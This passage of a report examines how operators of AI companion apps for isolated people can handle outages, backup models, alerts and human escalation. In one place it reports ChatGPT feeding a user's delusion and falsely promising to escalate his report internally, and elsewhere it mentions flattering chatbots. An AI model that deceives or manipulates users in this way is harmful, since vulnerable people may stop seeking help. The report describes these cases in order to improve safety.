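None of these telecoms rules applies to an app just because lonely people depend on it. The landline and outage rules bind phone companies and the firms that carry their calls. EN 50134 is a technical standard, so it binds a company only where a law or contract refers to it, and it does not cover a chatbot with no alarm function.

New York and California have laws aimed at companion chatbots. The two laws have similar rules on users who express suicidal thoughts, and both require operators to make clear that the companion is not human. Neither sets a minimum availability or a maximum rate of failed replies.

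Health rules apply in two situations. One is when a health or care organisation supplies the companion. In England, the standard DCB0129 requires makers of health software to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, and DCB0160 places similar duties on the organisations that use the software. According to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, developers who want the NHS to adopt their product must meet the standards. These requirements would cover an app supplied by Doreen's local hospital, but they may not apply if her son buys the same app in an app store.

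These standards may soon carry more legal force. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" the 2018 versions. Recent legislation allows future versions to be legally binding, including on software suppliers. Every focus group in the review identified gaps in the standards' scope, including AI governance. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

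Health rules also apply when the product is a medical device. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, whether a product counts as one depends mainly on the maker's intended purpose, as shown by its advertising, its instructions and what the software does. A companion app is probably a medical device if its maker offers it as a treatment for depression, but probably not if the maker offers it as company for lonely people, since loneliness is not a disease. Doreen's dependence on the app does not change what its maker intended. The boundary is less clear for functions such as scoring a user's suicide risk and sending the score to a clinic.

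Makers of medical devices generally use the standard ISO 14971 to show that they have managed the risks. ISO's *Medical devices*, published in June 2026, gives guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, but excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. A company that builds a medical device on a chatbot therefore has to manage the device's risks without that guidance.

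So for most companions the law sets no reliability target, and the operator has to choose one.

### Whether an AI should be anyone's only contact

Some people would say the operator should not be choosing a reliability target for such a system at all, because no AI should be anyone's only contact. Others think this ignores that, without the AI, these users would often have no support.

The best argument against sole reliance is that nobody else is there to catch the system's failures, and it holds however good the models are. Even with 99.99% availability and half as many failed replies, five of the 500 crises would still go wrong each year. A second person who independently caught 70% of these would reduce the five to 1.5, which would be very hard to achieve by engineering alone.

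Companies' incentives also bear on how reliable the system must be. Vecchione and colleagues say their 18 interviewees face a "structurally unfair tradeoff", because they accept the risks for lack of other support while companies design the systems to keep them talking. One participant told the chatbot to stop asking questions and still could not get the last word. Another found that the chatbot's questions made her "spiral worse", and later resolved the matter by talking to a human therapist. They also cite experiments in which prolonged use of a flattering AI left people less satisfied with their human relationships and less inclined to ask friends and family for advice. If that is common, these systems help to cause the isolation that is supposed to justify their use.

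The main argument on the other side is that isolated people would go without support if the operator turned them away. Telling Doreen that she ought to have a friend would not provide one, so nobody would answer any of the 500 messages. With the companion, about 487 would get an adequate reply, even at 99.4% availability and with 2% of replies failing.

The interviews support this side too. Participants valued an immediate, non-judgemental listener and help putting their feelings into words. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. Vecchione and colleagues report an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States in 2025.

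None of this shows that people with nobody else do better with a chatbot than with nothing. The interviews included only people who had kept using chatbots, not those who disliked them and quit. Some early trials of therapy chatbots found that depressive symptoms fell, but company employees ran several of the trials, and the chatbots were more tightly controlled than a general assistant. The experiment in which regular ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely without AI doesn't settle the question either, because many of them had other people to turn to.

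*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts a companion as harmful if someone is worse off overall with it than they would be either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. A companion that comforts Doreen every night but jealously discourages her from ringing her son might be better than nothing and still harm her, because a better design would not discourage those calls. The paper is mostly speculative about how often such harms occur. But its definition separates whether to offer the service from how good it has to be, two decisions that the dispute treats as one.

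For those who think nobody should rely on an AI alone, the most important target is to get the number of users without a second contact as close to zero as the operator can. The targets for the AI itself can then be somewhat looser, because other people will catch some of its failures. For those who compare the service with no support, the minimum is low, because even 95% availability is better than none.

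That low minimum is reasonable only where the person would otherwise have no help, and this differs between the three jobs. Someone who wants comfort at three in the morning often has nowhere else to turn. Doreen, who wanted advice about a decongestant, might otherwise have rung the pharmacy. When the job is noticing that something is wrong, the app may replace something better. If her son used to ring every day and stops because he was told the app would watch over her, the company has to compare the app's alert with his calls.

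The arguments for turning Doreen away and for giving her a service only just better than nothing are therefore both weak. Ofcom had a similar problem with people whose only phone was a landline that would fail in a power cut. It let phone companies keep serving them, but did not accept that such a phone was good enough just because it was better than none. It required the companies to find these customers and give them a free backup.

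## Building the system to fail safely

A battery keeps a landline working through a power cut, but Doreen's AI companion can fail in more ways. The model, her broadband, the login system and the program that sends the morning alert can each stop while the others keep working, so each needs its own backup.

Nearly all the advice on building such backups comes from cloud computing and telecoms. Research on AI services has used invented conversations or companies' incident records, and nobody appears to have tested these practices with people who depend on an AI companion. The closest to an exception is the daily test call that telecare alarms make from older people's homes, but this is recommended practice rather than the result of a trial.

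### A second model provider

A company that rents its model from one provider can arrange for another to take over when the first fails. On paper the gain is enormous. Ninety days contain 129,600 minutes, so if each provider has 99.4% availability:

one provider down: 0.006 × 129,600 = 778 minutes, or about 13 hours

two independent providers both down: 0.006 × 0.006 × 129,600 = 4.7 minutes

The second figure assumes independent failures, but a power cut in a data centre, a fault in the internet's address system, or one command sent to every server can cause several at once, according to AWS's *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems*, an article from Amazon's cloud business. Engineers often allow for this by supposing that a fixed share of each system's failures also takes down its backup. If the share is a tenth:

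common-cause failures: 0.1 × 0.006 × 129,600 = 77.8 minutes

separate failures that happen to coincide: (0.9 × 0.006)² × 129,600 = 3.8 minutes

Together these make about 82 minutes, or 1.4 hours.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both providers down, per 90 days |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 12 minutes |
| 10% | 1.4 hours |
| 30% | 3.9 hours |

Even at 10%, the second provider removes nearly 90% of the downtime. A third would save only another four minutes if the common causes hit all three. (Some would hit only two, so a third provider is worth slightly more than that.)

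The 10% is a guess, but not an especially pessimistic one. ChatGPT and Claude both had problems for 93 minutes on 3 September 2026, which equals about 12% of the downtime that Notebookcheck calculated for claude.ai over 90 days. The company's own servers also add downtime that no contract with a model provider will reduce. If they are up 99.9% of the time, they add 130 minutes, more than the two providers' joint failures.

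Rival providers can share a supplier without their customers knowing. Cloudflare delivers pages for about a fifth of websites. Its outage on 18 November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT and reportedly Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). An operator should therefore ask each provider which cloud, region, delivery network and login service its API relies on.

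Another model from the same provider is a poor backup. In data Chu and colleagues collected up to August 2024, about 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of the services they studied, compared with 8% of OpenAI's incidents affecting all four of its services. Renting the same model from a different host, such as an OpenAI model from Microsoft's cloud, would keep the companion's manner. But OpenAI's own services also ran on Microsoft's cloud at the time of the study, so both hosts could fail together.

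A second provider also has drawbacks. It receives some of the users' most private conversations, and the company has to write and test its instructions for two models. It may also be overloaded when the company needs it, because the failed provider's other customers will be looking for a backup too. The AWS article describes a neighbourhood where the home internet failed, everyone switched to their mobile phones, and the mobile network slowed down.

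Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, ran into a version of this. They sent 100 simulated conversations at once to a backup that accepted 15 requests a minute. The rejected requests all tried again every two seconds, which kept the backup over its limit until the whole system crashed. Their remedy was to wait longer after each refusal and add a random delay:

wait in seconds = the smaller of 30 and (2^a + a random number between 0 and 1)

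Here *a* is the number of earlier retries. The random part spreads requests over only a few seconds, and it disappears once the wait reaches 30 seconds. A company with thousands of tablets needs a wider spread, and it should pay for enough reserved capacity at the backup to serve its users.

### A backup that forgets

Suppose the switch works and Doreen gets a reply within seconds. The new model may still know nothing about her.

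Pandey and Singh built 150 artificial conversations to test whether a backup model could recall earlier details after the main model failed. Each conversation opened with a fact, such as a favourite cuisine, and ended with a question about it after several exchanges on other subjects. The test software then made the main model fail and passed the question to a backup model from another company. The backup recalled the fact in 744 of 750 switches when it received the whole conversation, and in none when it received only the last message.

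The zero was inevitable because the model was never sent the information it was asked to recall. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company in this business, call the last-message method the industry standard, but they also describe products that resend the identical request, including any history the app had put in it. Their benchmark is therefore more useful as a test design than as evidence of how often real AI companions lose the conversation history.

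It also leaves out long-term memory. Doreen may not have mentioned her husband's death in tonight's conversation, or for months. Unless the company keeps such facts in its own records and sends them with each request, the backup could ask her how her husband is.

Storing and forwarding histories can itself go wrong. In an early version of the test software, fragments of other conversations got into the history sent to the backup, and the share of correct answers fell to about 28%. In a real companion, the same bug could reveal one user's secrets to another. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a related bug in which two processes saved the same conversation at once and one erased the other's additions. Every request still returned a success code. Pandey and Singh argue that silent faults like this are the most serious kind, which is plausible, although their catalogue has only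 five entries, two of them silent.

### The order of fallbacks

If the second provider fails too, the company needs something simpler to fall back on. One sensible order is this:

| Order | What Doreen gets | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another provider's model, with her history | Failure of the main provider | May share the fault or feel like a stranger |
| 2 | A small model on her tablet | Failure of her broadband or the company's servers | Likely to be worse at advice and in a crisis |
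| 3 | A scripted reply | Failure of every model | Cannot respond to what she wrote |
| 4 | Phone numbers stored on the tablet | The same | She needs a working phone and must be able to use it |
| 5 | A text message or automated phone call | A dead tablet | Useless if the phone shares the fault |

This order suits an evening chat, but when a message suggests danger, the app should show the phone numbers at once, whichever level it has reached. The company should also check that the last level is separate. The call should go to a mobile, because Doreen's landline may run over the same broadband as the companion.

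Some engineers would object to building so many layers. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks, meaning different mechanisms for the same job, because they are hard to test and may hide bugs for years. Around 2001, Amazon's shopping site displayed delivery times from temporary copies of a database. If a copy failed, the web server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the copies failed at about the same time and the flood of queries locked up the database. The whole site and Amazon's warehouses worldwide went down, which did far more damage than missing delivery times would have.

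The AWS article recommends spending on the main system first, which is good advice for an operator with only one unreliable server. But its objection to fallbacks applies mostly to elaborate ones that place new demands on a system already under strain, and a phone number stored on a tablet places none. AWS also accepts that an airport needs whiteboards when its displays fail, because passengers still have to find their gates. Similarly, Doreen still needs support when her system fails and she has nobody else.

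One of the article's alternatives suits Doreen well. Amazon sends some of its servers login credentials hours before they need them, so the servers can keep working if the supply of new ones is interrupted. The company can likewise put the scripts, phone numbers and failure messages on Doreen's tablet before anything breaks, and keep her logged in through an outage.

### When the backup is worse in a crisis

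In the earlier example of 500 crises a year, three happened during an outage. Suppose a second provider's model answers all three but gives a failed reply in 6% of crises, three times the main model's rate. On average, 0.18 crises a year would get a failed reply, instead of three getting no reply.

That favours having even a fairly weak backup, unless its bad replies do much more harm than no reply. Some might, because false reassurance could keep Doreen from ringing anyone, whereas an error message could send her to the phone. The small model on her tablet should therefore not answer questions about medicines or symptoms, and should instead give her the number of someone who can.

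A weak backup can also stay in use for too long. If a faulty switch left every user on it for a month, about 42 crises would reach the weaker model, and 1.7 more of them would get a failed reply than with the main model. That would cancel over half of the year's gain. The company needs an alarm that goes off when the backup has been in use too long, and a record of which model wrote each reply.

The wide spread of scores on DistressBench showed how much models differ in a crisis, so the company must test the backup model separately. The test should use the same crisis conversations and target as the main model's test, and the backup should have the instructions it would have in use.

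It should also switch models halfway through some of these conversations, as Pandey and Singh did. In one test, the user might mention suicidal thoughts, talk about television for a while, and then write, "I think I'll say goodnight now." The switch would come just before that last message. If the backup model wishes the user sweet dreams, it fails the test, even though the same reply would be fine in a new conversation.

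It is harder to measure whether the backup feels like a stranger. The company could ask volunteers who know the companion well to talk to both models, without knowing which is which, and say whether anything felt wrong. Instructions about tone will narrow the difference but probably not remove it, so the app should tell users when a substitute is answering. Otherwise, Doreen may think her companion has become cold towards her.

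This conflicts with AWS's advice to use a backup constantly so that its faults are noticed. For most software, that means sending the backup a share of ordinary traffic, but here it would make Doreen's companion change character every few days. The company can instead test the backup on staff accounts and volunteers, or send it copies of real messages, with users' permission, without showing users its replies.

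### Heartbeat checks in both directions

A heartbeat check is a regular signal whose absence raises an alarm. Doreen's tablet needs to detect when the service is unavailable, and the service needs to detect when she has stopped responding.

The tablet should not rely on the provider's status page to tell whether the service is working. Notebookcheck (2025) reported that on 3 September 2025, ChatGPT users found every reply missing from their conversations while the status page listed the service as fully operational. A response from the server is not enough either, because the model behind it may be unable to answer. Ranganathan and colleagues found that about 74% of Microsoft's serious incidents produced a general server error, which they took as a sign that gaps in monitoring had let requests reach systems that could not serve them.

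Asking for a real reply at every check would be expensive, because ten thousand tablets checking every five minutes would request 2.88 million replies a day. The company can instead test the model itself once a minute and pass the latest result to each tablet that checks in. These tests also work at three in the morning, when too few people are writing to set off an alarm based on the errors they get.

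One missed signal is weak evidence of a fault, so the tablet should wait for perhaps three in a row. It should then try to reach an unrelated website to find out whether the fault is in Doreen's broadband or at the company. Once it knows, it should switch to the fallback and show the message for that fault, and report the fault by text if it has a mobile connection.

The service needs separate signals from the tablet and from Doreen. If the tablet is checking in but Doreen has not answered her morning greeting, something may have happened to her. If the tablet has also gone silent, the battery may just be flat, but the company no longer knows whether she is safe. Both cases should trigger a louder reminder where possible, then a phone call, and then an alert to the neighbour or staff.

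False alarms are unavoidable. If 2% of 10,000 users miss the morning greeting each day because they slept late or went out, the system sends 200 false alerts a day. If 300 users a year fall and cannot reach a phone, as in the earlier example, there is less than one real case a day, so about one alert in 250 is real. If a reminder and a phone call clear up 95% of the false alarms before an alert goes out, ten false alerts a day remain and about one in 13 is real. These checks also delay help for someone who has fallen, perhaps by half an hour, and the company has to decide whether sparing neighbours the false alerts justifies that delay.

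The company faces the same choice when it monitors its own service. Chen and colleagues found that 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised for Microsoft's generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for its other services. They describe one monitor that goes off when more than 4% of calls fail in an hour. With a lower threshold or a shorter period, it would catch faults sooner but raise more false alarms.

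False alarms about users also come in clusters. A broadband fault in one town can make hundreds of tablets go offline at once. The company should group these alerts so that staff can see the pattern, but staff should still contact each person by another route, because the network fault may not be the only problem. If a storm caused it, someone may have fallen in the dark.

If the program that looks for unanswered greetings stops, the company receives no alerts, just as it would if everyone were well. The program should therefore send a daily message to a separate system, hosted elsewhere, confirming that it has checked all 10,000 users. That system should raise an alarm if the message is late.

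The Optus outage in Australia shows why this check has to test the whole path, because the network looked healthy while emergency calls failed. According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), about 75% of emergency calls from the affected areas failed for almost 14 hours. A test emergency call from each area would probably have revealed the fault within minutes. The equivalent for a companion is an invented user who never answers the greeting, which should trigger an alert to a test phone every day. If the phone doesn't ring, the real alerts may not be working either.

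### What the failure message should contain

During an outage in June 2024, ChatGPT's home page announced in pirate speak that it was at capacity, and Claude's website displayed an error about rendering server components, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*. The joke is harmless to someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet. A frightened person at three in the morning needs to know what has happened, whether it is her fault, and what she can do now. For Doreen, who lives in Britain, the message might read:

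> The companion is not working at the moment. The fault is at our end, and you have not done anything wrong. Your past conversations are safe. We will update this message at 3:30. If you are hurt or in danger, ring 999. For advice about your health, ring 111. If you would like to talk to someone, ring Samaritans free on 116 123, day or night. If your home phone is not working, use a mobile.

The company should give a time for its next update rather than for the repair, because it usually can't control how long the repair takes. It shouldn't say that conversations are safe unless it knows they are. If the fault is in Doreen's broadband, the company should tell her so and explain what to try. If the morning alert has also stopped, the company must tell her, because she may be counting on it.

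The message should come from the company, not the companion. A character that says it is unwell, or that it misses her, gives her something else to worry about. These suggestions rest on common sense, since there seem to be no trials comparing failure messages for people who rely on a companion.

The tablet can also save what she writes during the outage, but the company should not simply answer the messages in order when service returns. If she wrote "I'm frightened" at three in the morning and service returns at eight, apologizing and asking how she is now would be better than sending a cheerful reply to that message.

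### Releasing changes in stages

Many failures begin with a change the company itself made. The usual protection is a staged rollout, in which the company releases the change to a small share of users first and expands it only if nothing goes wrong.

Before the Cloudflare outage, the company was gradually rolling out a change to database permissions, but it did not stage the list that the database produced for its bot-detection software (Cloudflare, 2025). The change made the list twice its normal size. The list went to every machine on the network within minutes, and software that could not handle its size failed. For a companion, the equivalents of that list are the model's written instructions, its content filter and its lists of phone numbers. A one-line edit to any of these can affect every user, so they need staging as much as a new model does.

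Users who depend on the service should normally get changes last, but the early stages of a rollout reveal little about rare conversations. On a service with 100,000 users, about 150 people a week might show signs of suicidal planning, and a trial on 1% of users would include one or two of them each week. If a fault spoiled a tenth of crisis replies, the company would need 29 such conversations, or about 19 weeks of the trial, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It has to test crisis replies before release because a staged rollout would take too long to reveal the fault.

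When something goes wrong, the fastest repair is often a rollback to the previous version. Chen and colleagues found that rollbacks resolved 15.2% of Microsoft's serious generative AI incidents, twice as many as code changes did. But a rollback is only fast once staff know what to undo. At Cloudflare, an automatic test detected trouble within minutes, but engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's separately hosted status page happened to fail at the same time. They took about three hours to restore an earlier version of the list. A record of every recent change, with a tested way to reverse each one, would let staff find the faulty change sooner. A company that rents the model behind its app also has to make sure that the provider still offers the old version.

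Users need a safe way to reach the system during a planned change. According to RNZ (2025), the review of the Optus outage found that the approved upgrade method shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. Before staff switch off a server, someone should confirm where its users' messages will go, then send a test message.

Monitoring has to check what replies say as well as whether they arrive. Bad output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied. In some, a content filter let harmful text through or blocked harmless requests, and a faulty processor could turn replies into gibberish. A company can catch some of these failures by sending a fixed set of test messages to the live service every few minutes. The set could include a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, a question about taking a decongestant with blood pressure tablets, and a question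 to an invented widow's AI companion about her husband's name. A harmless question about grief would show whether the filter had become too strict.

Software can check whether a reply contains the right name or phone number. It is much less reliable at judging whether the reply is kind or sensible, so people still need to read a sample of replies.

### Rehearsing an outage

The simplest way to rehearse a failure is to turn off the main model and see what happens. Ticong suggests that staff should then be able to finish the same task through the backup without requesting new access, rebuilding the context or waiting for an engineer. ContinuityBench adds several kinds of failure to imitate: a request that times out, a server error, and a refusal because of a usage limit. This is useful because software that handles one of these may mishandle another.

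An AI companion needs failure tests that ordinary office software does not. Using a test tablet, staff should unplug the router, let the tablet's battery run down, block logins, and stop the program that checks for unanswered greetings. They should also disable both model providers at the same time. For each test, they should record how long the user would have waited and whether the right person received an alert.

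A test inside one company will miss problems that involve several organisations. *Exercise Disconnect and Reconnect* (2025), from Australia's Department of Infrastructure, describes how Australian ministers, officials and phone companies met a month after the Optus failure for a simulated outage that covered coordination and the effects on vulnerable groups. An operator could hold a smaller exercise with its model provider, its alarm centre and a few of the neighbours who have agreed to respond.

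Unannounced tests on dependent users would be wrong, because they could cause the distress that the safeguards are meant to prevent. The company could instead announce a drill. It could tell Doreen that the companion will stop for ten minutes on Tuesday at eleven, with staff ready to help, and ask her to try the fallback. The drill might reveal that she can't read the numbers without her glasses, or that the neighbour's number is two years out of date, though it would not show how she would react to a real failure at night.

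## Putting people behind the system

A drill can confirm that the neighbour's number is right, but in a real emergency the neighbour has to answer the phone and go round. An alert doesn't help Doreen until it reaches someone who can act on it. Care services use the term "escalation" for passing a conversation or an alert to such a person.

For each kind of alert, the company should write down who receives it, how long that person has to act, and who receives it next if they don't respond. For example, when Doreen misses her morning greeting, staff might have ten minutes to ring her. If they can't reach her, the neighbour might have half an hour to confirm that she is all right. If the neighbour doesn't do so in time, perhaps because they are on holiday, staff ring the ambulance service.

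The person who acts could be one of the operator's staff, a counsellor on a crisis line, a friend the user named in advance, or a care worker. Most services will need more than one of these, because they tend to be unavailable at different times.

### Staff who read flagged conversations

In staff review, software flags a worrying message and puts the conversation in a queue. A reviewer reads enough of it to judge the danger, then closes the case, writes to or phones the user, or alerts someone else. Any detector will flag many people who are in no danger, so the reviewer has to read the conversation before taking any drastic step.

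Safety flags protect users only if someone reads them. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses over a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT convinced a man called Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in those transcripts. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally".

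A false promise of this kind could be worse for Doreen than a refusal, because she might stop looking for help and wait for a call. The companion should tell her that a person is on the way only after the alert system has confirmed it, and the company should test for this.

Large companies have started this work only recently. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress around the time of the flattering GPT-4o update in spring 2025. OpenAI now has people who do this, but apparently too few. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that searches millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Sarah, who used to do this work, felt that she was reading people's diaries for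 a living.

OpenAI gives a more reassuring account. It says that a trained person reviews every safety notice before it goes to a user's chosen contact, and that it tries to complete this review "in under one hour", according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT Expands Safety Options With New Trusted Contact Feature for Adults*. Both accounts could be accurate, since the one-hour aim covers only those notices. The share of reviews that met the aim would be a more useful figure.

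User reports are not a dependable substitute for detection. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, suggests that such reports can go unanswered.

Reviewers also need to know what action they may take on what they read. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the account of an 18-year-old but did not tell the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Canadian police allege that she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings. A threat to others differs from a lonely person's despair, but banning an account is a poor response to either. If the user has nobody else, the ban removes their main source of support, and the company can no longer see whether they are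 getting worse. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI can now end a conversation that fixates on violence, which has a similar but milder effect.

Staff review works for people who have no one to name as a contact, as long as the company knows how to reach them. A reviewer in California who dials 911 gets a Californian call centre, which cannot easily send an ambulance to Doreen in Britain. The company therefore needs her phone number, her address, and a direct number for her local emergency services. It should collect these when she signs up for the alert, because a frightened person may not answer questions about her postcode.

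At least one reviewer has to be on shift at night. If reviewers only work from nine to five, a message that a user sends at 11 p.m. waits ten hours for review.

### How long the queue gets

Suppose a large service produces 1,000 alerts a day and each takes six minutes to review:

1,000 × 6 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 staff-hours a day

100 ÷ 24 = 4.17 reviewers at work at every hour

This leaves reviewers no time to stretch or to recover from what they have just read. With only four reviewers, the team clears 40 alerts an hour while 41.7 arrive, so the backlog grows by 40 a day. After a week, 280 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits seven hours for review.

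Five reviewers can keep up on average, but alerts come in bunches. If they arrive at random and review times vary around six minutes, standard queueing theory gives

average wait = chance that all reviewers are busy ÷ (alerts the team can clear per hour − alerts that arrive per hour)

For five reviewers, this is 0.62 ÷ (50 − 41.7) = 0.074 hours, or about four and a half minutes.

| Reviewers at work | Share of their time spent reviewing | Average wait before review |
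|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | More than all of it | Keeps growing: 7 hours after a week |
| 5 | 83% | 4.5 minutes |
| 6 | 69% | 1 minute |
| 7 | 60% | 20 seconds |

The table is based on a constant rate of alerts throughout the day, which is unlikely. Suppose alerts come at twice the average rate between 8 p.m. and midnight, and more slowly at other times, so that the daily total is still 1,000. Five reviewers then fall behind by about 33 alerts an hour during the evening. By midnight 133 alerts are waiting, and a person who writes at that point waits two hours and 40 minutes. The team doesn't clear the backlog until 8 a.m. To avoid this, the company needs at least nine reviewers in the evening, although four are enough for the rest of the day.

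Six minutes is also too short for the cases that matter most. If 2% of the alerts lead to a 45-minute phone call, those 20 calls add 15 hours of work a day. Five reviewers are then busy 96% of the time, and the average wait rises to around half an hour even without an evening peak.

The company can sensibly have reviewers read the most alarming messages first, but the software that raised the alerts also ranks them. A message that understates the writer's despair may go to the bottom of the list and stay there as new alerts are ranked above it.

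Human review would require a large staff at the biggest services. OpenAI's estimate, which NPR also cites, implies that about 1.35 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Spending six minutes on each user would take 135,000 hours a week. That means about 800 reviewers on duty at all times, which would take 4,500 employees if each spends 30 hours a week reading. OpenAI would not need a person to read all of these conversations, but a very small team could read only a tiny fraction.

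A small company has too few alerts to keep its own reviewers busy. If its companion for older people produces 20 alerts a day, reviewing them takes two hours. But someone has to be available for all 168 hours of the week, which takes five or six employees working 30 hours each, and they would spend more than 90% of their time waiting. It would do better to pay a telecare alarm centre that already has staff awake at night. The company would have to train those staff to read conversations, since they are used to answering calls from pendant alarms.

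### Handing over to a crisis line

The simplest handover is a phone number in the chat. A button that starts the call saves the user a step. A member of staff can also stay with her until a counsellor answers, so that she isn't alone while she waits. With her permission, the staff member can pass on a short summary so that she doesn't have to explain everything again.

OpenAI mainly uses the simpler forms. Its *Our commitment to community safety* explains that ChatGPT shows local crisis resources, encourages people to contact professionals or people they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. Users still have to contact these sources of help themselves.

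Crisis lines work well as backup at night, at least in countries where one is always open, such as Britain (Samaritans) and the United States (988). They also suit people with no one to name as a contact, because callers need only a phone.

Handing someone over to a crisis line works less well when the line is busy. 988 passes calls that a local centre can't answer to a national backup, but the caller may still have to wait, and she may hang up. The companion should therefore not treat the handover as complete once it has shown the number. It can stay in the conversation, ask after a few minutes whether anyone answered, and offer a second line or a text service, though after a disaster both lines may be busy.

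A company should contact crisis line operators before it sends users to them. An AI companion with a million users and an oversensitive crisis detector could fill a small helpline's queue with people who did not want to call.

### A contact named in advance

OpenAI, for example, has published a detailed procedure for its trusted-contact feature. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, an adult user chooses one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that raises serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests that the user reach out to the contact first and offers ways to start the conversation, as Thurrott describes. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a notice, which can arrive by email, text, WhatsApp or the app.

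The contact receives a notice that suicide came up in a worrying way, with encouragement to check in but no transcript. Leaving out the transcript protects the user's privacy, but the contact cannot tell from the notice whether to call that evening or drive over immediately.

OpenAI warns that the feature is "not an emergency service" and that a contact may not always be able to respond right away. At night the contact is probably asleep. If Doreen named her son and he lived in Sydney, he would be awake at three in the morning British time but could not knock on her door. Each account can have only one contact, so if that person is on a plane, there is no one else to try.

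To see how much this matters, suppose that 30% of users name someone and 80% of those people accept. Suppose also that the software flags 80% of genuine crises, reviewers confirm 90% of these, and 60% of contacts see the notice within an hour. All of these rates are guesses. The share of crises in which a contact knows within the hour is

0.30 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 10%

Among users whose contact has accepted, it is 43%. A second contact who is equally likely to see the notice, independently of the first, would raise that to 60%. But the biggest loss comes at the start, because most users in this example never name a contact. An operator that wants the feature to work should put more effort into helping people choose a contact than into shortening the review.

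Some people will decline to name someone because they want to keep their troubles from the people close to them. Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT, had several good people she could have named, but it is impossible to know whether she would have.

Other users have nobody to name as an emergency contact, so the feature doesn't help them, and being asked for a name may hurt. When the system asks for a name, the company should also offer a substitute, such as a volunteer from a befriending charity, a warden, or the alarm centre's own responders. It should get each substitute's agreement first. Otherwise a pharmacist, for example, could become the emergency contact for 30 customers without having agreed to it.

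An alert can also fail before it reaches anyone. OpenAI can notify parents when a teenager seems to be in danger, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report in which those alerts did not arrive. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media in which promised protections for teenagers did not work. A parent who expects an alert may watch less closely, so an alert that doesn't work can leave a teenager worse off than no alert at all. The operator's daily test alerts should cover these notices too.

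### Scheduled calls and visits

A scheduled call is the best of these arrangements for noticing a fall, because it can alert someone when the user doesn't answer, while the others depend on her writing something first.

CareCall, from the South Korean technology company Naver, is probably the best-documented example. It uses a large language model to phone socially isolated people, typically once a week, and chat about topics such as meals, sleep and health. Public workers and teleoperators monitor the results and call anyone who doesn't pick up or who mentions something worrying. A local official may also visit.

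Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023) observed focus groups and interviewed users, teleoperators and developers of CareCall, 34 people in all. They found that the calls eased loneliness, gave teleoperators a fuller picture of each person and relieved them of some of their work. The open-ended conversation also made some health needs harder to meet, and the three groups had different expectations of the system. In a second study (2024), the researchers analysed 1,252 call logs and interviewed nine users after CareCall gained long-term memory. People told it more about their health when it remembered them, though some worried about privacy and it still dealt awkwardly with chronic illness.

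This is good evidence that such calls can be welcome and useful to staff, but neither study measured how many emergencies the calls missed, so we can't tell from them how safe the calls are. If Doreen falls at a random moment, a weekly call will come three and a half days later on average, and possibly seven. A daily call cuts the average to 12 hours, which is still a long time to lie on the floor. Someone at high risk of falling therefore needs a pendant or a sensor as well as calls.

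The case for automating the calls is that people could not make them all. Giving 10,000 users a five-minute call every day would take 833 hours a day, or 139 people each making six hours of calls. If software makes the calls and 5% need a five-minute follow-up from a person, the follow-ups take only 42 hours a day, or seven people. Some follow-ups, particularly visits, will take much longer.

New York State has tried a different arrangement with ElliQ, a talking robot for older adults. From 2022, the State Office for the Aging supplied it to more than 800 people, whom county offices for the aging helped to choose. The robot does not replace an emergency alarm. The state reported a "95% reduction in loneliness", which could mean that loneliness fell by 95%, a surprisingly large effect, or that 95% of users felt less lonely. The figure is based on users' own reports, with no comparison group,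 and does not cover emergencies. A state that supplies such a robot still has to decide who will check on a user who usually talks to it but has stopped.

Scheduled calls usually happen by day, so someone who falls after supper waits until the next one. Unanswered calls pile up when care workers are busy, so each needs a deadline for follow-up and a supervisor who can see when it is overdue. Weekends need particular attention because a call that goes unanswered on Friday afternoon can wait until Monday. Follow-up by a care worker most helps people who have no one to name as a contact, because the care worker becomes their contact.

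### What the law requires

American laws on companion chatbots require a crisis protocol, but the best-known ones do not require a human being to do anything.

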